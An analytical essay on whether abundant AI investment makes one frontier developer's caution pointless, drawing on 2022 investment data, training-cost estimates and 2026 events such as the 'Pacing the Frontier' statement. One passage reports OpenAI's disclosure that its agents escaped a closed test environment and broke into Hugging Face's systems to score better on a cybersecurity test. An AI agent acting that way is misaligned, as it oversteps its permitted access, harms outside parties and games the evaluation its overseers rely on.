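# AI investment in 2022 and whether capital flows make one developer's caution ineffective

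## What is the argument that money makes one developer's caution pointless?

Building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models takes very large sums of money. Most of it goes on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run the models), and much of the rest goes on a small pool of sought-after researchers. In 2022 investors put tens of billions of dollars into privately held AI companies, and spending on AI has grown enormously since. Many people inside the industry, and many who fear what it might build, argue that with this much money available, if one company slows down because it thinks its next model could be dangerous, investors will fund a less careful company to build the same thing, and the first company's sacrifice will have achieved nothing.

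The argument holds that any one frontier developer is replaceable, because capital can make up for whatever that developer declines to build. Frontier developers are the companies able to train models at or near the best existing level of capability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, put their number at roughly five in June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come up most often in this debate, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. With so few developers, it is not obvious that any one of them is as replaceable as a single wheat farmer, whose empty field doesn't change the price of bread.

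### Ways of holding back

A developer exercises unilateral caution when it chooses to train, release or publish less or later than it could, without any promise that rivals will do the same. The most drastic form is not training a model at all, and a milder one is training it later. OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

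A developer can also finish a model and delay its release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that in September 2026 Musk doubted research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer can also keep its research results private, so that competitors learn less from it, or move staff and compute from making models more capable to making them safer. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in June, described a stranger option in which the developer with the best model lets everyone else use it for frontier AI research but does not use it for that itself. Howard reasoned that the frontier would then stay where it was. He did not want to slow anything down, and meant the idea as a test of developers who say they do.

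These choices give rivals different openings. A developer that does not train leaves chips idle and investors looking for somewhere else to put their money. One that trains but delays release gives up customers and revenue, though it keeps its technical position for a time. Secrecy gives rivals no new opening and deprives them of information they had been using. Safety work helps rivals if the developer publishes it. An argument about capital flows therefore applies most strongly to the decision not to train and has little to do with secrecy, a difference that talk of "pausing" tends to hide.

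### The argument step by step

Few people set the argument out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Capital for AI is plentiful.
2. Capital seeks the developer that moves fastest.
3. Rivals can use that capital to do what the cautious developer leaves undone.
4. So the field's course does not change when one developer holds back.

The first premise is less secure than it looks, because capital can be abundant in total and still be dangerous for any one developer to take on. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion that year, and that Anthropic had announced $50 billion for data centres and other infrastructure in the United States. It also reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building on this scale could be "ruinous" for a company whose revenue forecasts were even slightly off. This risk matters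 because the argument needs rivals to take on more capital than they already have.

The second premise is about what investors reward. They might reward speed, but they might also reward revenue or a reputation that large customers trust, and the fastest company does not always have these. Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year in which it publicly backed regulation and export controls on chips. This is weak evidence against the premise, since supporting rules for everybody is different from slowing down alone, but it suggests that investors look at more than speed.

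The argument depends most on its third premise. To train a model, a developer with money still needs chips, power and people who know how to use them, and each of these can run short. Amodei thinks this obstacle is small because he believes the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if rivals replace the missing work completely and without delay. If a leading developer is four months ahead of the next and stops for a year, rivals that carry on exactly as before will reach its old position after four months and continue from there. The pause therefore delays the frontier by four months, though the leader gave up twelve. If the leader's investors and engineers move to the rivals, the delay shrinks, perhaps to two or three months. Only this further reduction depends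 on money changing hands. The reduction from twelve months to four happens because other companies were already close behind, and it would happen even if no investor moved any money. A developer that was not in the lead could stop without delaying the frontier at all, also for reasons unrelated to capital.

### Who has put it, and in what words

Around 2022, the worry was mostly about the character of the developers who would take the lead, and less about money. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) collected the objections then circulating among people concerned about AI risk. By Grace's summary, the blogger Scott Alexander feared that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful of them, so that "the reckless ones will get there first" and caution would make things worse. Another objection was that slowing down is futile because it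 only delays the same catastrophe by a few years.

Amodei has discussed the role of money more often than any other head of a frontier developer. In August 2025 the Stripe co-founder John Collison asked him, in the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, whether too much regulation and too little progress was the greater danger. Amodei answered that he neither favoured stopping the technology nor thought it possible. He said that geopolitical adversaries would carry on, and that whenever he had proposed even slight restraint he had found "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

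In context, this line describes opposition, though people quote it as if it described rivals replacing a developer that holds back. The owners of the capital have an interest in speed and resist proposals to reduce it. That is a claim about politics, and it applies to a law binding every developer at least as much as to one company's private decision. *The Adolescence of Technology* contains both ideas. On replacement, Amodei wrote: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." On opposition, he wrote that AI promises so much money, trillions of dollars a year, that even the simplest safeguards struggle to get through. He called this "the trap". Anyone who uses the first idea to argue for common rules in place of lone restraint has to address the second, because the same money makes those rules harder to pass. By writing "nearly as fast", Amodei also concedes that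 there would be some delay, and he leaves open how much that delay is worth.

Anthropic as a company made a similar argument in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of the work of developing new models its existing models had taken over. In a passage that Futurism quoted, the company said a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to all stop under the same conditions. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company thinks a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less. This is a weaker claim than the fourth step of the argument, which is that such a pause would accomplish nothing.

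### "Pacing the Frontier"

The most widely signed version of this argument is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by employees of several frontier developers and published on 28 July 2026. It came out amid alarm over OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* with 1,224 signatures; Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

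The signatories start from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need a way to gain time. But they wrote that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They chose the word "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

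Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. Support below the leadership was uneven. In a tally from the first evening, which Mowshowitz reproduces, 546 signatures came from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (about 2%). Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, and its absence matters as much as the signatures to an argument about what rivals would do.

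The statement is good evidence that people at these companies feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that doing so would achieve nothing. Commentary on it has tended to confuse the two claims. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is about willingness. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that a company slowing by itself would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. That is mainly about harm to the company, though it hints at harm to everyone else. Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. A player who holds back alone ends up worse off but still changes the result for the other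 player, so even under this comparison, one developer's restraint would have some effect.

### Who rejects it

Grace listed the objections in order to dispute them. In an essay for Time, she again stated the opposing case, that if a safer developer pauses, a more reckless one may end up in charge, and then argued against it. She thinks the economic forces driving the race are weaker than people assume, and in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) she added that companies can race even when it isn't in their interest.

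In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that technology "bends toward money" but denies that this makes any outcome inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He also notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the field to slow. But Karpf proposes a rule for all developers, which does little to answer the argument that one developer's caution is pointless.

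Amodei accepts only part of the argument. In November 2026 he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also defends Anthropic's founding idea, that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be, and he says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the third premise. If rivals could fully make up for whatever one developer leaves undone, Anthropic's presence would make no difference.

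### Four things "effective" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "effective", which covers at least four different results.

**A later date for a given capability** is the effect that the fourth step of the argument denies, and the only one that the four-month example above concerns. The value of a delay depends on when it comes. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He was discussing a coordinated slowdown, but if a year is that valuable, a few months gained by one company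 acting alone should have some value.

Delaying a dangerous capability does not always lower the risk of disaster. If the careful developer drops out and a careless one leads, the capability may arrive later but under the careless developer's control, a fear Grace recorded in 2022. A developer may also lower the risk from every model, including its rivals', without delaying the capability, if it moves its researchers to safety work and publishes what they find.

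Amodei argues that one company's good practice can make its rivals safer, because it attracts staff and customers and others copy it to compete. He calls this the "race to the top". In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, regardless of what other companies did. Outlook India reported that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced that decision, since Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. A company also gives up far less by letting evaluators in than by leaving a model untrained.

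In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported his departure and the reaction of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but believed Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon's reason for leaving, that he would not take part, holds whether or not Anthropic replaces him.

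## How much was invested in AI in 2022?

The argument assumes that capital for AI is plentiful. The best-known evidence for 2022 is in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It puts private investment, meaning money invested in privately held AI companies, at $91.9 billion. That was 18 times the 2013 level but 26.7% less than in 2021, the first annual fall in a decade.

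Corporate investment, a broader measure, came to $189.6 billion, about a third less than in 2021. It includes private investment, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public offerings. Private investment fell by 35.5% in the United States, to $47.4 billion, and by 41.3% in China, to $13.4 billion. Investors made 3,538 private deals worldwide, 12% fewer than in 2021, and the number of newly funded AI companies dropped from 1,669 to 1,392.

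### What counts as AI investment

The figures come from Quid, a data firm that tracks more than eight million companies. Quid searched their business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". About 7,500 of the matching companies had raised more than $1.5 million over ten years, and Quid's software kept the 7,000 that looked most relevant. This definition is broad enough to include GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars, which raised $2.5 billion in the largest private deal of 2022. Medicine and healthcare drew more money than any other field, with $6.1 billion.

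Two entries in Stanford HAI's table of the largest private deals look doubtful: $2.15 billion for Idience, a South Korean drug company, and $1.5 billion for Uali, an Argentine drone company. The written summary of the three largest deals omits both without explanation, although either was large enough to belong there. Uali's deal makes up nearly all the AI investment recorded for Argentina that year. If both entries are mistakes, the worldwide total is about 4% too high. The number of deals above $1 billion, which reportedly rose from four to six while every smaller size class shrank, would have stayed at four.

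However, the total leaves out the value of 540 of the 3,538 deals, because investors did not disclose it.

Who receives the money also matters for an argument about what rivals could build. Quid defines private investment as the sale of newly issued shares or debt, so the company gets the cash and can spend it on chips and researchers. In an acquisition, the buyer pays the previous shareholders. The largest acquisition of 2022 was Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, a speech recognition company, for $19.8 billion. The next four were Citrix (remote-access software), Avast (antivirus programs), AspenTech (industrial software) and Vivint (home security systems). These five takeovers cost $57 billion, or 30% of all corporate investment that year, and very little of that money could have helped anyone train a model. The same is true of most minority stakes, in which the buyer takes over existing shares.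 Private investment is therefore a better measure here than total corporate investment, which roughly doubles the apparent supply of capital.

Both totals leave out a great deal. The notes to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), an inflation-adjusted version of the same series, list the main gaps as companies' internal research, their capital expenditure and public funding. (The notes also describe the series as covering only privately held companies. That can't be quite right, since Nuance and Citrix both traded on the stock market until their takeovers.)

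The most serious gap in the $91.9 billion figure is companies' internal spending. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta funds its AI research from advertising revenue, so the figure excludes the budgets of two of the main frontier developers. Someone who worried in 2022 that Google would overtake a more cautious company could have learned almost nothing from it about Google's resources.

Chinese state money is also missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese government guidance funds, investment funds the state sets up to earn returns and serve its priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid's figure for private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025 is $131.8 billion. The periods differ, but the state's contribution was clearly substantial.

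### Why the figure for 2022 keeps changing

Later editions revised the 2022 figures upward. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts private investment for 2022 at $103.4 billion and corporate investment at just under $235 billion. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) raised both figures again, and the 2026 edition left them unchanged.

| Edition of the AI Index | Private investment in 2022 ($bn) | Acquisitions in 2022 ($bn) | Corporate investment in 2022 ($bn) | Fall in private investment from 2021 |
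|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 189.6 | 26.7% |
| 2024 | 103.4 | 117.2 | 235.0 | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 113.0 | 121.4 | 253.3 | 22.3% |
| 2026 | 113.0 | 121.4 | 253.3 | 22.3% |

The common claim that investors put "tens of billions" into AI companies in 2022 was correct by the first estimate but is slightly too low by the latest. Since the first edition, the estimate of that year's private investment has risen by 23% and the estimate of corporate investment by 34%.

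Stanford HAI says the totals for past years sometimes rise because Quid constantly adds companies to its database. Acquisitions account for about three-quarters of the first revision to the corporate total. Among countries, the figure for the United States changed most. American private investment in 2022 was first reported as $47.4 billion, but the growth rates in later editions imply about $55 billion in the 2024 edition and $61 billion in the 2025 edition. The figure for China hardly changed between the first two editions.

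Part of the increase may come from companies that were only later identified as AI companies. Quid identifies them by the words on their websites, and after 2022 many companies had reason to add "AI" to theirs. If a software firm did so in 2024, its funding round from 2022 could then be counted as AI investment. The published method doesn't show how often this happened, but it would make the AI boom look older and broader than it seemed to investors at the time.

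The 2024 edition raised the number of private deals in 2022 to 3,994, but its growth rate for newly funded companies implies that there were only about 1,290 of them that year, about 100 fewer than first reported. Quid may have discovered that some companies first counted as newly funded had raised money earlier.

AI investment fell in 2022 in every revision of the data, because Quid raised its totals for both 2021 and 2022. Private investment fell by more than a fifth and corporate investment by about 30%.

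### The OECD's count

AI companies received 30% of the venture capital invested worldwide in 2022, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). By 2025 their share had risen to 61%, or $258.7 billion.

For the same year, Stanford HAI reports $344.7 billion of private investment, a third more than the OECD. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses the Preqin database and counts venture capital, which is money for young companies from specialised funds and, in the OECD's version, from the investment arms of large corporations. Stanford HAI's figure uses data from Quid, which also includes private equity and privately placed debt. Because the counts differ, subtracting one organisation's 2022 figure from the other's 2025 figure would not measure growth.

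The OECD also offers a rough idea of how much all such counts miss. Using national accounts, its researchers estimated that companies and public bodies in the European Union may have invested as much as €294 billion in AI-related assets in 2023, about 2.4 times the OECD's total for AI venture capital that year. The method is experimental, and "AI-related" may cover a lot of ordinary software, but even half that amount would exceed the venture capital total.

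### What the fall means for the argument

In 2022, interest rates rose, share prices fell, and funding shrank for start-ups of every kind, not only AI companies. This made it harder for AI companies to raise money. By the first count, the number of AI deals worth between $500 million and $1 billion dropped from 13 in 2021 to 5, and those worth between $100 million and $500 million dropped from 277 to 164. Anthropic's $580 million was the third-largest private AI deal in the United States that year.

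The claim that investors would fund a replacement for whatever a cautious developer gave up was weaker in 2022 than in 2021. If a leading developer had held back its next model in the summer of 2022, a start-up hoping to take its place would have had to raise money when large rounds were becoming rare. It might have succeeded, since investors with a strong reason to back one company can do so in a bad year. The fall in start-up funding affected only rivals that needed outside investors. It did not prevent Google and Meta from catching up, because they could pay for research from their profits.

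An annual total is poor evidence for or against the premise, and what happened afterward is more informative. The total counts deals that took place, but the argument depends on deals that would have taken place if one developer had stepped aside. A low total can mean that investors were unwilling or that few companies sought money on terms investors liked, and a high one can mean that investors had already committed all they were willing to invest.

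OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In 2023, according to Stanford HAI, investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content, grew almost ninefold, from a little under $3 billion to $25.2 billion. Total private investment in AI still fell by another 7% worldwide, because investment in other kinds of AI fell by more than investment in generative AI rose. Private investment in all AI rose by 22% in the United States and fell by 44% in China.

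This sequence supports part of the argument. Once investors saw a product they believed in, they put over $20 billion more into generative AI within about a year, even though the market was still shrinking. Capital for frontier developers was scarce in 2022 partly because few people thought those developers needed it, and the scarcity ended quickly. But the money came after a company had released something impressive, so it doesn't show that investors would have funded the same thing if the company had kept its product to itself.

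### How small 2022 looks now

The 2026 edition carries the series up to 2025. These are its totals, with the revised figures for earlier years:

| Year | Private investment ($bn) | Corporate investment ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Private investment passed its 2021 peak only in 2024, then more than doubled the next year. Generative AI's share rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly half in 2025. The United States received 3.5 times as much private investment as China in 2022, by the first count, and 23 times as much in 2025. Stanford HAI recorded 28 deals above $1 billion in 2025, and one of them, OpenAI's $40 billion round, was worth more than a third of all private AI investment in 2022. Anyone who argued in 2022 that investors would always fund another developer was describing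 a market in which very little of the money went to anything like a frontier developer, though by 2025 a large part of it did.

The spending that these totals leave out has also grown fast. The large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, build most of the data centres that frontier developers use. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, or their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The total was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the four companies would take about seven weeks to spend as much as the revised total for private AI investment in 2022. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and have told investors to expect more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion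 dollars that year, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

Adding this spending to the investment totals would count some money twice. Developers rent much of their compute from the cloud companies, so a dollar that an investor gives a developer can end up paying for a data centre that already appears in a cloud company's accounts. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud division, which also serves customers with no interest in AI, and Amazon spends money on warehouses too.

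Figures for capital expenditure also need checking. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capital expenditure at more than $150 billion. In late October 2025, Alphabet was forecasting $91 billion to $93 billion for the year, according to Fortune's *Meta revenue soars but so do AI expenses* (2025). Fitzgerald's figures imply that Google spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which fits Alphabet's forecast and makes the higher number very hard to believe.

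Until recently, the cloud companies could pay for all this out of what they earned. In the first nine months of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft took in $401.7 billion in cash from their operations and spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026, they took in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial report. (These sums are a little lower than Fitzgerald's because he also counts leased equipment.) Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, but bought back none in the same months of 2026.

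They have also turned to outside investors. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supporting Meta's sale, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found from regulatory filings that five companies, now including Oracle, spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than the cash their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations, while the other four drew on their reserves or raised money.

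In 2022 the richest rivals of a cautious developer could have expanded without having to persuade investors. In late 2026 most of them already spend more than their operations bring in, so to expand further they would have to run down their reserves or persuade investors, many of whom are uneasy. The four cloud companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, reported by PYMNTS, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. Just over half expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut within six months.

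This doesn't mean that investment is about to stop. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, much of it for computing capacity and energy, and it can't easily withdraw from those contracts if investors become less enthusiastic. But a rival that wanted to expand further because another developer had stopped would need money beyond these commitments, and some of it would probably have to come from investors who already think the companies spend too much. Extra money also can't always provide capacity quickly. In October, Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

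## How much of that money could pay for a leading model?

Very little of the private investment in 2022 went to companies trying to build leading AI models. In Stanford HAI's breakdown by field, healthcare received the most, followed by data management and cloud tools ($5.9 billion), financial technology ($5.5 billion), cybersecurity ($5.4 billion) and retail ($4.2 billion). Self-driving vehicles received $1.3 billion. The field closest to language models, which combines natural language processing with customer support, received $1.0 billion, about 1% of the total.

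These categories are only a rough guide. The 25 fields add up to $56 billion, so at least $35 billion of the $91.9 billion lies outside them. That remainder seems to include Anthropic's money, because the company's labels ("artificial intelligence", "information technology" and "machine learning") match none of the 25. Zhejiang Hozon, a Chinese maker of electric cars, is labeled under data management, cybersecurity and sales software. Hozon and GAC Aion together raised $4.4 billion in four rounds, which is a third of the private AI investment recorded for China and over three times the worldwide figure for self-driving vehicles.

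Stanford HAI's later figure for generative AI is a better estimate of the relevant share. It is a little under $3 billion, or about 3% of the total. If that figure includes Anthropic's $580 million, one company received about a fifth of it. The figure also covers image generators and writing tools built on other companies' models, so companies trying to build frontier models received less than $3 billion.

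### What a leading model cost in 2022

The most capable model that OpenAI trained in 2022 was GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the cost of its final training run at $40 million. That sum covers electricity and the value the hardware lost while the model trained. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, which gives roughly this formula for the hardware:

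cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × fraction of a year spent training × 0.32

By this formula, hardware worth $500 million loses about $40 million in value over three months of training. But a developer has to obtain the hardware first, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the equipment used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Renting avoids most of that outlay, but their cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on lost value.

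Developing a model also involves experiments and failed attempts, which raise the compute needed to an estimated 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For four models studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, including the shares employees received. Together, these ranges imply that GPT-4 cost very roughly $70 million to $300 million to develop, for a company that already had the chips.

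The $91.9 billion of private investment in 2022 would have paid for more than 2,000 such final runs, or for about 115 sets of the hardware. That was clearly enough for another GPT-4, but most of the money belonged to companies that had neither the plans nor the expertise to build one.

### Who could pay

Anthropic was the main start-up trying to join the leading AI developers. It announced a $580 million funding round on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Other investors included his associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of research on the dangers of AI. Anthropic had raised $124 million the year before, bringing its total to $704 million. That was less than the price of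 GPT-4's hardware but enough to rent chips for a training run of GPT-4's size.

The investors in this round were unusual. Bankman-Fried also funded work on AI risk, and FTX went bankrupt that November. The round is therefore weak evidence that ordinary investors in 2022 were eager to fund another frontier developer.

OpenAI relied on Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 (Guo, Ao and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic*). In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a further multiyear investment. Press reports put it at $10 billion, more than three times what all generative AI companies had raised in 2022.

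Google and Meta had far larger budgets. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022, and Meta spent about $35 billion. Most of this spending was unrelated to language models, but either company could have bought GPT-4's hardware with about 2% of its research budget. Alphabet had two leading AI laboratories until DeepMind and Google Brain merged in 2023.

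### What money could not quickly buy

Anthropic had about 40 employees when it raised its $580 million, or $14.5 million per employee. It could afford to hire almost anyone, but few people had ever trained a very large language model. Its founders had learned how at OpenAI. Guo and colleagues report that Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and that 14 other researchers eventually followed. They brought experience from building GPT-2 and GPT-3.

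Much of that experience was unpublished. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, it had stopped publishing its models' size, hardware and training methods. A rich newcomer could hire people who knew these details or repeat the experiments, but repeating them took time as well as chips. The chips also had to be in one place with fast connections between them, so a company could not match GPT-4's cluster by renting a few machines from each of a hundred suppliers.

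A developer also had to believe that building larger models would be worth the money. Amodei told an interviewer that the group that left OpenAI was convinced that models would keep improving with more compute and that "there's almost no end to this". In 2022 this was still a minority view, even among companies that could easily afford to test it. Meta published OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, a delay that lack of money can't explain.

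Before ChatGPT convinced more people that scaling would be profitable, a developer that kept its best results private was withholding evidence that a much larger investment was worth making, and its rivals could not buy that evidence.

### How replaceable was one developer in 2022?

Outside China, the serious contenders were OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta and a newcomer, Anthropic. There were so few that losing one could have mattered a lot. No start-up could have replaced OpenAI within a year, because too few people knew how to build a leading model.

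But one capable rival is enough to replace a developer, and Google was one. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as GPT-3. It also designed its own AI chips. If OpenAI had stopped that summer, Google could have gone on to build something like GPT-4 without raising outside money.

The pessimists were right that in 2022 rivals had enough money to build a leading model if one developer held back. Their case is weaker on timing, because a rival that can afford to build something may not decide to build it for years, as Meta's experience with OPT suggests. Some developers were also easier to replace than others. Anthropic had a model in closed testing but no public product, so its withdrawal would have deprived the field of a future competitor and some safety research without much changing the date of the next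 leading model.

### What the frontier costs in 2026

Private investment in AI tripled between 2022 and 2025, which made the leading companies much larger. But there are still only about five frontier developers, partly because the cost of a leading model has risen even faster than investment.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports faster growth, 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and also projects that the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. A scenario study, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), puts the current cost of a frontier run at roughly $1.5 billion, nearly 40 times the estimate for GPT-4. It projects a cost of $18 billion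 by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce.

The same study predicts that the cost of matching the previous frontier will fall from tens of millions of dollars to a few million, because developers can start from open models that anyone may download. If that is right, rivals can cheaply replace a model similar to existing ones. Building a substitute for a developer's next, still unbuilt model costs far more, and only a handful of companies can attempt it.

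Anthropic, a frontier developer, had to disclose its finances in a prospectus before selling shares on the stock market in November 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) had announced a private funding round of $65 billion, more than a hundred times the size of its 2022 round. The stock market listing raised $81.3 billion and a private share sale alongside it raised another $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Together, the listing and the accompanying sale exceeded the first estimate of all private AI investment in 2022, but not the latest one.

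The investment firm Baillie Gifford put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing. Peter Singlehurst of the firm told the same newspaper that it expects most of the value in AI to go to whoever is at the frontier, and thinks Anthropic is the most likely to stay there. This supports the premise that investors seek the fastest developer more directly than any investment total does, although it is only one investor's view.

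Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Reaching the frontier had therefore used less than $10 billion of investors' money, net, because revenue covered much of the cost. A rival starting today would probably need more, because it would have to pay today's prices for training before it had customers.

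Compute takes up more than half of Anthropic's spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, when its total operating costs were about $17 billion, based on the revenue and operating loss in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The share was similar over the first nine months, when compute cost roughly $18.8 billion, judging by the increase reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

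Most of that compute does not serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of the year, free access for up to 7%, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%. That 66% came to $5.9 billion in six months, about four times the scenario study's price for a frontier run. Staying at the frontier therefore costs far more than a single run. A developer could also cut its research substantially without taking chips from customers. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses these accounts to argue that it might be cheaper to take extra compute for safety work from capability research than from customer service.

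Developers can buy some things faster than they could in 2022. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but it bought $5 billion of short-term compute when demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter. It paid much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A rival with enough cash could presumably do the same, at least until the spare capacity ran out.

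That money could not buy the leading companies' private models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these companies have more capable systems internally than they offer the public. These systems increasingly do work that depended on scarce engineers in 2022. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, yet Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express. A developer that keeps its best model off the market may still use it to build the next one, while a newcomer has no comparable model to use.

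### Contracts for compute

Frontier developers have promised to buy far more compute than they now use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Reuters found a figure of at least $518 billion over a decade in a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of that spending or must pay it even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

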